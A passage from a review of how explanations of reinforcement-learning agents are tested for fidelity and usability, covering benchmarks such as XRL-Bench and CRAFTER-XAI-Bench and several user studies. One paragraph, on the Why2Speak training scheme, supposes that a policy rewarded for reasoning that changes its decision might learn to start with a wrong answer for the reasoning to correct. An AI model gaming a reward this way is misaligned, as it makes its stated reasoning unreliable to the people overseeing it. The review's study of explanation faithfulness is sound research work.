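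Repeated information also made it harder to find the cause of the model's choice in the input. Garbling the list of actions changed the choice only when the list was the model's only source of the information it needed. In about half of the valid steps, the model had already used the same page element and could recover it from the record of its own actions. The part of the input that affects the choice therefore differs between steps of the same task.

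The standard remedy is to compare two runs that differ in one respect and copy activity from one to the other. The researchers tried to create such pairs by removing the model's chosen valid action from the list, but this produced an error in only 38% of cases. The two runs also diverged so much after a single step that comparing their activity could no longer isolate a cause.

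## How the methods compare on fidelity

Researchers tested decision trees that copy a network by counting how often the trees chose the same action as the network. They tested a Sokoban agent's plans by altering the plans and observing where the agent went. These results are hard to compare, as are most fidelity scores, because each kind of explanation needs its own kind of test.

### Tests for different kinds of explanation

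A decision tree or finite-state machine that copies a network can choose actions itself, so researchers can run both on the same inputs and count how often their actions differ. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) gives this as the general approach for explanations that can simulate a model. The result depends on which states the researchers use.

Heat maps and Shapley values can't choose actions, so researchers test them by changing the highest-ranked features and measuring how much the network's output changes. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes two common versions of this test. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the output after deleting the top features, and sufficiency is the drop after deleting everything else. For a faithful explanation, the first drop should be large and the second small.

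When the delivery robot has an obstacle ahead and a low battery, the battery's comprehensiveness is 0, because removing the low battery from the input doesn't change the probability of stopping. Keeping only the low battery lowers that probability only from 0.9 to 0.7, so the battery does fairly well on sufficiency.

Some methods pick out the important moments in a run. To test them, *RICE* (2024) finds the stretch with the highest average importance, replaces the agent's actions there with random ones, and measures the change in reward, d. The score is

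log(d / d_max) − log(l / L)

where d_max is the largest possible change, l is the length of the stretch and L is the length of the run. If randomising a tenth of the run causes half of the largest possible change, the score is log 5, or about 1.6. A high score shows that the agent's actions in those moments mattered, but not why the network chose them.

Testing an account of a network's internals calls for intervening on them. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) turned such tests into a benchmark for language models, and *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes the scoring. For a circuit, a set of components thought to perform a task, the benchmark measures how much of the model's behaviour the circuit reproduces at different sizes. For a concept, it changes the concept inside the network and checks whether the output changes as expected.

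Researchers can test a written explanation by checking whether the network behaves as the explanation leads a reader to expect. For example, if the explanation attributes a robot's stop to an obstacle, a reader will expect the robot to keep driving without the obstacle. If the robot would usually still stop because its battery is low, the explanation fails the test.

When the text is the agent's own reasoning, researchers can also alter it. *Why2Speak* (2026) compares a policy's decisions after complete reasoning, truncated reasoning and neutral filler. It also uses probes to check whether the stated reason matches the one represented in hidden activity. In one training scheme, a correct decision earns 30% more reward if finishing the reasoning changed the decision. A policy trained this way might learn to start with a wrong answer for the reasoning to correct, in which case the truncation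 test would no longer be good evidence of fidelity.

### Matching the outputs and matching the process

External fidelity is how well an explanation matches a network's outputs, and internal fidelity is how well it matches the process that produces them. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls internal fidelity "explanatory faithfulness". *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) makes a similar distinction between behavioural and mechanistic faithfulness for robot policies that write out their reasoning. Mechanistic faithfulness requires the policy to compute its action through the reasoning. Researchers can judge behavioural faithfulness from recorded text and actions, but they need an intervention to establish mechanistic faithfulness.

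This distinction is not the same as the one between model-agnostic and model-specific methods. A gradient map comes from the network's weights, but it shows which inputs matter, so deletion tests measure only its external fidelity. Researchers can test an account of hidden activity both ways, by altering the activity and by checking what the account implies about outputs. Model-agnostic explanations can have high external fidelity, but they can't distinguish networks A and B, the two versions of the robot's policy with identical outputs.

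Some authors use "internal" more loosely. *Unifying VXAI* (2025) suggests testing a copy's internal fidelity by computing SHAP values for the copy and the original, then counting how many of their top features match. This is useful because a copy can agree with the network on every recorded state while relying on different features. But if the SHAP values come from a model-agnostic version, the test could not distinguish network A from network B, so it would be a stricter test of external fidelity, not a test of internal fidelity.

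### XRL-Bench

*XRL-Bench* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2024) applies the same tests to several attribution methods, using networks trained for six games. The networks receive a list of numbers in cart-pole, Lunar Lander, Flappy Bird and a commercial basketball game, and images in Breakout and Pong.

The study compared seven methods on the first four games. Integrated gradients, DeepSHAP and GradientSHAP use the network's gradients or structure, while LIME, SARFA and the blur method use only its outputs. The seventh, TabularSHAP, is the study's own method. It trains a collection of decision trees to imitate the network from recorded states and actions, then computes Shapley values for the trees.

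One pair of tests sets features to zero and counts how often the network still picks the same action. The other pair adds a little random noise and measures how far the output moves. Each pair covers the features that a method ranks highest and those it ranks lowest. These are some of the results for cart-pole:

| Method | Same action, top features zeroed (lower is better) | Same action, bottom features zeroed (higher is better) | Change from noise in top features (higher is better) | Change from noise in bottom features (lower is better) |
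|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabularSHAP | 0.134 | 0.960 | 0.452 | 0.522 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.260 | 0.837 | 0.654 | 0.311 |
| LIME | 0.613 | 0.564 | 0.646 | 0.329 |
| SARFA | 0.602 | 0.558 | 0.503 | 0.569 |

The comparison does not include a random ranking. In a random ranking, the top features would be no different on average from the bottom ones, so the two scores in each pair would be about equal. By that standard, TabularSHAP did very well when features were set to zero but worse than chance when noise was used. LIME did the reverse, and SARFA did worse than chance in both cases.

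A likely reason is that the tests measure different things. In cart-pole, zero means a centred cart or an upright pole, so setting a feature to zero can change the state a lot. Adding a little noise tests how sensitive the network is to small changes around the actual state.

Across the four games with numerical inputs, model-agnostic methods had the best score in 13 of 16 comparisons. On images, gradient-based methods had the best score in all eight comparisons. Xiong and colleagues conclude that gradient-based methods are significantly more faithful on images than methods that alter the input. However, they did not test TabularSHAP or LIME on images, and those two methods accounted for 12 of the 13 model-agnostic wins on numerical inputs.

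They also ranked features by both signed and absolute scores, and kept the better result. This gave most methods two chances to do well, but SARFA and the blur method only one, because their scores are never negative.

### CRAFTER-XAI-Bench

A newer benchmark tests written explanations of policies. Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, trained three networks to play Crafter, a two-dimensional game resembling Minecraft. One network seeks diamonds, one hoards items and one avoids attacking monsters. The benchmark has 41 scenarios, each with a network, a game state and a question such as "Why does the model collect wood?" It scores an explanation in three steps:

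1. A language model reads the explanation and writes five predictions, each consisting of a change to the game state and the action that should follow.
2. The researchers make each change and run the network.
3. The score is the share of predictions that match the network's action.

The language model proposes the tests, but the network's own behaviour determines the answers.

| Source of the explanation | Score |
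|---|---|
| Raw output of SHAP, HIGHLIGHTS and a counterfactual search | 0.20 |
| Language model without explanation tools | 0.14 |
| Language model that uses tools freely | 0.18 |
| Language model with a fixed workflow | 0.17 |
| Fixed workflow, then general reflection | 0.18 |
| Fixed workflow, then testing each claim (FAX) | 0.46 |

Kim and colleagues' method, FAX, splits a draft explanation into separate claims. It tests the doubtful ones by editing the game state and querying the network, then removes or rewrites those that fail. General reflection on the same drafts did not improve them, so FAX's gain did not come from rewriting alone. All the language-model explanations scored at least 0.95 for fluency, so fluency did not indicate which were faithful.

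The 0.46 is hard to interpret because the study gives no chance level for Crafter. The standard game has 17 actions, so a uniform guess would be right about 6% of the time. A better baseline would always predict that the edit leaves the action unchanged, which could score much higher.

FAX may also benefit because its checks resemble the benchmark's. An explanation that reports the result of an edit can lead the evaluator to propose the same edit. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some explanations lead to easier tests than others and that no people took part in the evaluation.

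Kim and colleagues also tested explanations of classifiers for diabetes, credit and criminal reoffending, where chance is 0.5. A language model without tools, which never queried the classifiers, scored 0.74, against 0.70 for FAX. It could evidently guess from general knowledge how such classifiers behave. They then removed each classifier's most important feature and retrained it. FAX scored 0.71 on the new classifiers, while the language model fell to 0.60 according to their table, or 0.68 according to their text. A high score can therefore reflect knowledge of the task rather than of the network.

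### Are model-specific methods more faithful?

Methods that look inside a network describe its process more accurately, almost by definition. Shared tests give little evidence that they are also more accurate about which inputs matter. In *XRL-Bench*, the image results favour methods that use gradients, but the other results favour methods that do not.

*DeepFaith* (2025) compares model-agnostic and model-specific methods on ten fidelity metrics. On one task with a simple network, the average ranks (lower is better) were 2.3 for DeepLIFT, 2.7 for LIME, 4.5 for deleting features one at a time, 5.2 for integrated gradients and 7.3 for GradientSHAP. The best and worst methods here are both model-specific. The network was not a policy, so this is only indirect evidence about agents.

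Black-box explanations can be exact. *STACHE* starts from one state, changes one feature at a time, and queries the policy at each new state. It keeps searching outwards for as long as the action stays the same, then reports the connected region of states with that action and the nearest states where the action changes.

Suppose the robot always takes its more probable action, and it has an obstacle ahead and a low battery. The search would find that the robot still stops if only one condition is removed, and drives on only if both are. Tests that remove one condition at a time would miss this combined effect. Every statement in the explanation is a recorded output, so the explanation has no approximation error. The method needs a policy with one action per state and a manageable number of states, and it can't show how the network reaches its decisions.

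Model-specific methods can also score almost the same on fidelity and still give different explanations, so access to the weights does not settle which explanation is right. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (Afifi, 2026) applied three model-specific attribution methods to networks that plan delivery routes. In the fidelity test, altering the location that a method ranked highest changed 47–52% of decisions, with almost no difference between the methods. But for one type of network, plain gradients put about 60% of the importance on vehicle capacity and customer demand, while integrated gradients put over 40% on delivery time windows.

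Attribution methods can also be applied to a model's internal features, with mixed results. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compares the scores of 116 internal features with the effects of steering them. For SHAP and integrated gradients, the scores correlated only weakly with the size of the effect (0.26 to 0.28). In the study's linear setting, the scores did not predict whether a feature pushed the output up or down (correlation of −0.05).

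Results for other internal methods also vary. Mueller and colleagues found that features from sparse autoencoders were no better than plain neurons for locating concepts. The best method was distributed alignment search, which learns where a concept is from labelled examples. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, non-linear methods later brought substantial improvements. But a more flexible method, like a powerful probe, may partly construct the concept rather than find it in the network.

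### Why the scores do not form one ranking

Two fidelity tests can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves this for comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity, which is the average squared difference between the change in output that the attributions predict and the actual change.

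Even with a single fidelity measure, which of two attributions scores better can depend on which features researchers alter. For the robot with an obstacle and a low battery, the first attribution gives 0.5 to the obstacle and 0.3 to the battery, which are the Shapley values when "unknown" means switched off. The second gives 0.2 and 0, the fall in the stopping probability when each feature alone is switched off. If the test switches off one feature at a time, the second attribution is exactly right and the first is too high by 0.3 each time. If the test switches off both together, the probability falls by 0.8, which matches the sum of the first attribution's values, while the second's sum is too low by 0.6.

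*Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) reports a similar reversal on real data. LIME approximated the models best on average near the input, but its error was about 1.3 to 1.5 times that of two other methods on inputs that shared the features named in LIME's explanation.

Some tests also favour certain methods by construction. One test checks only the efficiency axiom, so exact Shapley values pass automatically. Huber and colleagues left the deletion test out of their Atari benchmark because it was too similar to how the saliency maps were made.

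The table below lists the main fidelity results for different techniques. The numbers in its last column are not comparable.

| Technique | Access needed | Fidelity test | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trees copied from drone policies (Farooq and Iqbal) | Actions | Agreement on held-out states | 97.9% agreement |
| Maps made by altering the screen (Huber and colleagues) | Q-values | Uncovering top-ranked pixels first | Best method depends on the starting screen |
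| TabularSHAP (Xiong and colleagues) | Actions | Setting features to zero | Best score in 7 of 8 comparisons |
| Gradient-based attributions (Afifi) | Weights | Altering the top-ranked location | 47–52% of decisions changed |
| Exact search (*STACHE*) | Actions | None needed, since each statement is a recorded output | Exact for the states searched |
| Finite-state machine (Koul and colleagues) | Hidden activity | Playing in the network's place | Same score in Pong, about half in Breakout |
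| Divided rewards (Juozapaitis and colleagues) | Control of training | Comparing predictions with possible rewards | HRA gave positive values to penalties |
| Probes of a Sokoban player (Bush and colleagues) | Hidden activity | Changing a box's planned route | Up to 80.6% success, against 4.1% for random probes at the same layer |
| Attribution graphs (Lindsey and colleagues) | Weights and hidden activity | Activating a different rhyme | Line ended with the chosen word 70% of the time |
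| Written reasoning (Young) | Text | Planting hints in the prompt | Models acknowledged 39.7–89.9% of influential hints |
| FAX (Kim and colleagues) | Outputs for edited states | Predicting actions after an edit | 0.46, against 0.20 for the next best |

Shanklin and colleagues argue that no single correct measure can settle such disagreements, because "accurate" has no definite meaning until someone decides what an explanation should tell its user. The test should therefore depend on the explanation's intended use. An engineer who worries that one of the robot's sensors might fail should switch off one feature at a time, but one who worries about a fault that disables both sensors should switch them off together.

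## How the methods compare on usability

A faithful explanation does not help an engineer who misreads it. To test whether people can use an explanation, researchers use subjective measures, such as how satisfied or confident people say they are, and objective measures, such as how well they predict an agent's next action, identify its goal or find a fault. Someone could rate an account of the delivery robot as clear and still wrongly expect the robot to drive on when its battery is low.

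Xiong and colleagues use "objective" differently, for measures such as fidelity that involve no people. They warn that explanations can score well in human evaluation because they are persuasive. This warning applies mainly to ratings, because persuasiveness alone would not help people predict an agent's actions correctly.

### Ratings and results

Few papers test explanation methods on people, and many of those tests are weak. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) found only 128 papers with such tests. Many of these papers only asked participants whether a method was explainable, or whether they preferred it to an obviously worse one. Gyevnar and Towers (2025) observe in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that studies of reinforcement learning also tend to rely on participants' opinions.

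People's opinions can fail to reflect real differences in how useful explanations are. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) compared actionable explanations with placebic ones, which look like explanations but contain no useful information. The actionable explanations significantly improved people's performance, but ratings in the final survey did not differ significantly. In *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), people who received placebic explanations were as satisfied with their agents as those who received actionable ones.

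People can also rate one type of explanation higher than another without performing measurably better with it. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022) gave 286 people multiple-choice questions about imaginary characters, with suggested answers from a virtual agent that was sometimes wrong. Seven groups each saw a different type of explanation for the suggestions, and an eighth group saw none. On a 30-question survey, counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have to change for another answer to be likelier, scored 177 on average, significantly higher than the 145 for tables of probabilities. But the groups did not differ significantly in accuracy, speed or how often they followed the agent's advice.

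Across all participants, the correlation between survey score and accuracy was only 0.15. The group that saw no explanations gave them an average score of 158, so the survey must partly measure something other than the explanations. The researchers wrote every explanation by hand, and the questions did not form a sequence, so the results cannot be used to rank methods for interpreting policies. They do suggest that people can prefer one format to another without making better decisions.

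People's ratings of an explanation sometimes match how well they perform with it, but researchers have to measure both to find out. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), people predicted the behaviour of a team of agents better with a new kind of explanation than with an older one, and also rated the new kind more highly.

### Identifying a Ms. Pac-Man agent's goal

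Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, measured both for four kinds of explanation. They trained Ms. Pac-Man agents with four different reward functions: one for eating dots, one for eating energy pills and ghosts, one for surviving, and one for losing a life quickly. They then showed 100 people a game screen with an explanation and asked which goal the agent was pursuing. Each person answered four questions for each kind of explanation:

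- Training video: what the agent did from a similar position during training.
- Reward summary: a description and chart of the rewards the agent expects over the next 40 steps.
- Action description: a sentence giving the agent's next action.
- SARFA map: a saliency map for the next action.

Guessing would be right 25% of the time. The table's last two columns combine the answers that participants marked "confident" or "very confident".

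| Explanation | Correct answers | Self-rated understanding (1–5) | Answers given with confidence | Correct among those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training video | 53.0% | 3.56 | 68% | 57% |
| Reward summary | 34.9% | 3.01 | 45% | 37% |
| Action description | 28.7% | 3.50 | 55% | 28% |
| SARFA map | 22.5% | 3.23 | 47% | 24% |

Participants felt they understood the action descriptions almost as well as the videos, although they did little better than chance with the descriptions. They gave the reward summaries the lowest ratings but did second best with them. Only with the videos was participants' confidence a useful guide to whether an answer was right. With SARFA maps, they gave nearly half their answers confidently, and about three quarters of those were wrong. An engineer with the same misplaced confidence might approve a faulty agent.

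Only the videos beat chance for all four goals. The reward summaries did well mainly on the goal of losing a life, which people identified 50.5% of the time. It was the only goal with negative rewards, so people could recognize it by the minus signs. For the other three goals, average accuracy was about 30%. Action descriptions did best on survival, at 46.5%, but participants chose survival more often than any other answer, which would have raised that figure even if the descriptions didn't help.

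When people were shown SARFA maps, their most common answer was wrong for every goal. Towers and colleagues suggest that the parts of the screen people consider important for a goal differ from those the network uses. Overall accuracy was 22.5%, close enough to the 25% expected from guessing that the difference could be due to chance. The overall result therefore shows that the maps did not help, but not that they made people do worse than guessing.

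The task also suited some explanations better than others, because people can infer a goal directly from a video of an agent's behaviour, whereas a SARFA map shows only what influenced one action. No group watched ordinary clips of the trained agents, so the study didn't test whether finding a similar moment in training helps more than showing any clip. Some participants also said they found the survey or the explanations confusing, and the researchers would include more questions and attention checks if they ran the study again.

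### Saliency maps with bars and with clips

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues tested saliency maps and reward bars on 124 people who had not studied AI. Participants watched an agent play a simple strategy game and, at each of 14 decisions, predicted which object it would attack. They then saw what it did, with saliency maps, reward bars, both or neither. At the end, they described how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions for accuracy.

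Only the group that saw both reward bars and saliency maps wrote significantly better descriptions than the group that saw neither (p = 0.005). With the groups pooled, people who had seen reward bars did better than those who had not (p = 0.012), while the equivalent result for saliency maps was weaker (p = 0.086). Eight people noticed the agent's exaggerated predictions of penalties for attacking its own side, and all eight had seen reward bars. This is direct evidence that the bars can help people find a fault, although most people who saw them missed this one.

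Extra information sometimes made people's predictions worse. At three of the 14 decisions, people who saw both explanations predicted worst and people who saw neither predicted best. Some participants in the combined group tried to take every map and bar into account, while people without explanations used simple rules, such as expecting the agent to attack the weakest enemy. The combined group also ran out of time 17 times, compared with ten for the other three groups together. At four other decisions, at least 75% of the people without explanations were right, so explanations could add little. When the agent made a counterintuitive choice, no group did better than guessing.

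Describing an agent's general method and predicting its next move are therefore different skills, and an explanation can help with one but not the other. The prediction task was also hard because participants had to apply what they had learned from earlier explanations to a new situation.

Huber and colleagues combined saliency maps with video summaries in a study of 133 people. They trained three Pac-Man agents with different rewards and showed participants clips chosen either by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV or at random. Half the participants saw the clips with relevance maps laid over them. Participants named the objects that mattered most to each agent's strategy. They also chose which agent in each pair they would want to play for them, with a bonus for picking the stronger one.

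| Clips | Score for important objects, no maps | Score for important objects, with maps | Correct comparisons out of 3, no maps | Correct comparisons out of 3, with maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.50 | 0.73 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV | 2.50 | 2.55 | 2.1 | 2.1 |

The choice of clips mattered more than the maps. People did significantly better with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips than with random ones at naming important objects, with or without maps, and at comparing agents when there were no maps. Maps did not significantly improve scores on either task. The researchers tested only whether maps raised scores, not whether they lowered them. With random clips, the score for naming important objects was lower with maps. With HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips, people who saw maps described the agents' strategies somewhat better, but this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.088).

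Many participants seem to have ignored the maps. They mentioned the green highlighting in fewer than a third of the reasons they gave for their answers about strategy, and in even fewer when they compared agents. The maps changed quickly as the video played, and beginners found them hard to interpret. In pilot tests, one agent had not yet learned which information was important, and its highlighting was spread across the screen. Some people took this as a good sign because they thought the agent was considering more information.

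These maps also distinguish poorly between the reasons for different actions, so the disappointing result may be partly due to poor fidelity. The scoring is also uncertain, because the researchers decided which objects were important partly from the rewards used in training. A network rewarded for eating power pills may not respond to them on the screen as a person would expect.

### Explanations during a shared task

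People who work with an agent have to use its explanations while doing something else. *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Fernandes and Sardinha, 2026) tested explanations in this setting with 38 people, most of them experienced gamers, who prepared food with an agent in the game Overcooked-AI. One part of the agent chooses a subtask, such as putting an onion in a pot, and another part carries it out. The explanation announced the chosen subtask in text or speech, so it came directly from a part of the policy that is interpretable by design.

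Teams scored 125 on average without explanations and 114 with them, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.136). Text and spoken explanations led to similar scores, and explanations had no significant effect on workload or ratings of the collaboration. Scores rose faster from session to session with spoken explanations than with none, but this difference was not significant either. The study was too small to detect a moderate benefit or harm, so it is not good evidence that explanations have no effect.

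In the study's pilot tests, constant announcements overwhelmed people, so the researchers limited them to moments when coordination mattered, at least six seconds apart. Several participants did not notice the announcement text until later sessions. The agent also sometimes changed its subtask halfway through, so a correct announcement could become wrong a moment later.

### Why these studies cannot rank the two families

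An explanation's format can affect its usability even if its content stays the same. In *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*, Tambwekar and Gombolay (2024) showed each of 231 people the policy of a simulated self-driving car in one of four formats: a decision tree, a paragraph of text, a simplified and indented text, or a short program. All four described the policy exactly, so they had equal fidelity.

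People predicted the car's actions better with the tree than with either text, but rated the simplified text as more useful than the tree. The texts were less helpful, relative to the tree and the program, for people with more computer science experience. Participants had watched an introductory video in which the car either finished its journey or crashed. Those who saw the crash had a worse attitude towards the agent, but this did not affect how well they used the explanation to make predictions.

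Comparisons between model-agnostic and model-specific methods usually differ in task, audience and medium as well as in access to the network:

| Study | Explanation | Access needed | Audience | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puri and colleagues | SARFA maps | Q-values | Chess players | Solving puzzles | Improvement |
| Towers and colleagues | SARFA maps | Q-values | General public | Identifying a goal | No better than chance |
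| Huber and colleagues | Relevance maps | Weights | General public | Comparing agents | No significant improvement |
| *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* | Reward bars | Control of training | People who had not studied AI | Describing an agent's method | Improvement |
| Fernandes and Sardinha | Announced subtasks | Control of training | Mostly gamers | Working with an agent | No significant improvement |

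SARFA maps helped chess players solve puzzles but did not help members of the public identify an agent's goals. The maps show which pieces matter to the next move, which is what a chess player needs to know, but identifying a goal requires knowing what the agent does over many moves. The reward bars in the studies by Septon and colleagues also suited the task they were used for.

A fair test of the two families would give the same people the same task with two saliency maps in the same colours, one from a model-agnostic method and one from a model-specific method. None of the studies here did this, so their results are better evidence of when particular explanations help than of whether access to a network's internals makes explanations more usable.

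### Showing internal activity to people without training

Relevance maps and reward bars have been tested with members of the public, but explanations of hidden activity, such as probes, extracted machines and attribution graphs, have hardly been tested outside expert groups. Chess grandmasters studied AlphaZero's concepts. The user study for *ConceptViz* (2025), a tool for exploring a language model's internal features, involved 12 computer science students who had already taken part in research on language models. *From Attribution to Action* (2026) interviewed practitioners about changing a network's internal activity.

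One likely reason is that the raw results mean nothing to most people until a researcher has named them. A participant can't use "channel 14", and if the researcher labels it "this box will move right", the study partly tests the label. Another is that many people don't need to know how the network works. A person who works beside the delivery robot wants to know whether it will stop, and networks A and B, the two versions of its policy with identical outputs, stop in the same situations. Their internal differences matter more to a developer who plans to modify the network.

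*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) suggests that ordinary users could benefit from interpretability tools, such as a display that warns them when a safety-relevant feature becomes active. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) tested a similar display, which showed people a chatbot's internal representation of them as they talked to it. The display changed people's attitudes towards the chatbot. Participants also found subtle biases that the researchers had not anticipated, including some related to socioeconomic status. This suggests that people can find faults in a network from its internal activity if someone has translated that activity into familiar terms.

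*PatchLens* (2026) gave non-experts more direct control by letting them change a language model's internal activity and watch the effect. They mostly blamed their difficulties on the tool's controls, whereas users of another teaching tool, Transformer Explainer, blamed unfamiliar terms and assumed knowledge. This suggests that a better interface might remove some of the difficulty. However, *PatchLens* users also reported trouble interpreting their tool's main display more often than Transformer Explainer users did, so the controls were not the only obstacle.

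### Proposals for objective measures

Gyevnar and Towers propose judging explanations by their "actionability", which they define as the ability to affect or change human behaviour. By itself, this definition would also count an explanation that misleads people. Their proposed measures mostly avoid the problem by checking people's answers against the agent or by scoring a shared task. They divide the measures between debugging, where someone wants to understand an agent or find out what went wrong, and teaming, where people and agents work together. Here is how each could apply to the delivery robot:

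| Purpose | Measure | With the delivery robot | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debugging | Predicting the next action | Will it stop or drive on? | Can be easy to guess, and says little about long runs |
| Debugging | Identifying the goal | Did training reward deliveries or saving the battery? | Needs several agents trained with different rewards |
| Debugging | Identifying the next sub-goal | Is it heading for the charger or a customer? | No agreed definition of a sub-goal |
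| Debugging | Finding a change that alters the action | What would make it drive on? | Checking for the smallest change takes a lot of computing |
| Teaming | Performance on the task | How many parcels do a person and the robot deliver together? | A team can do well without an explanation |
| Teaming | Conflicts | How often do they block each other? | Hard to measure |
| Both | Time taken | How long does a person take to answer or finish? | Very noisy |

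Each debugging measure limits what the explanation may contain. If an explanation states the next action, it is pointless to test whether participants can predict that action. Likewise, if it describes the goal, it is pointless to test whether they can identify the goal. Explanations that describe how a change would alter the action often reveal the answer to questions about such changes. Researchers can avoid this problem by asking about new situations, as Anderson and colleagues did when they asked for each prediction before showing the next explanation.

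Gyevnar and Towers also recommend including a group that receives no explanation, because people may be able to guess many answers. In some studies, this group could instead see a plain statement of the agent's next action. The action descriptions in the Ms. Pac-Man study served this purpose, and participants were no more accurate with SARFA maps. Gyevnar and Towers still recommend collecting ratings, because people may refuse to use an explanation they dislike and comparing confidence with accuracy can reveal misplaced trust.

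They also call for shared benchmarks and more realistic environments. *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (2026) proposes a measure closer to what developers need, since someone who correctly predicts that the robot will keep driving with a low battery may still not know how to correct that behavior.
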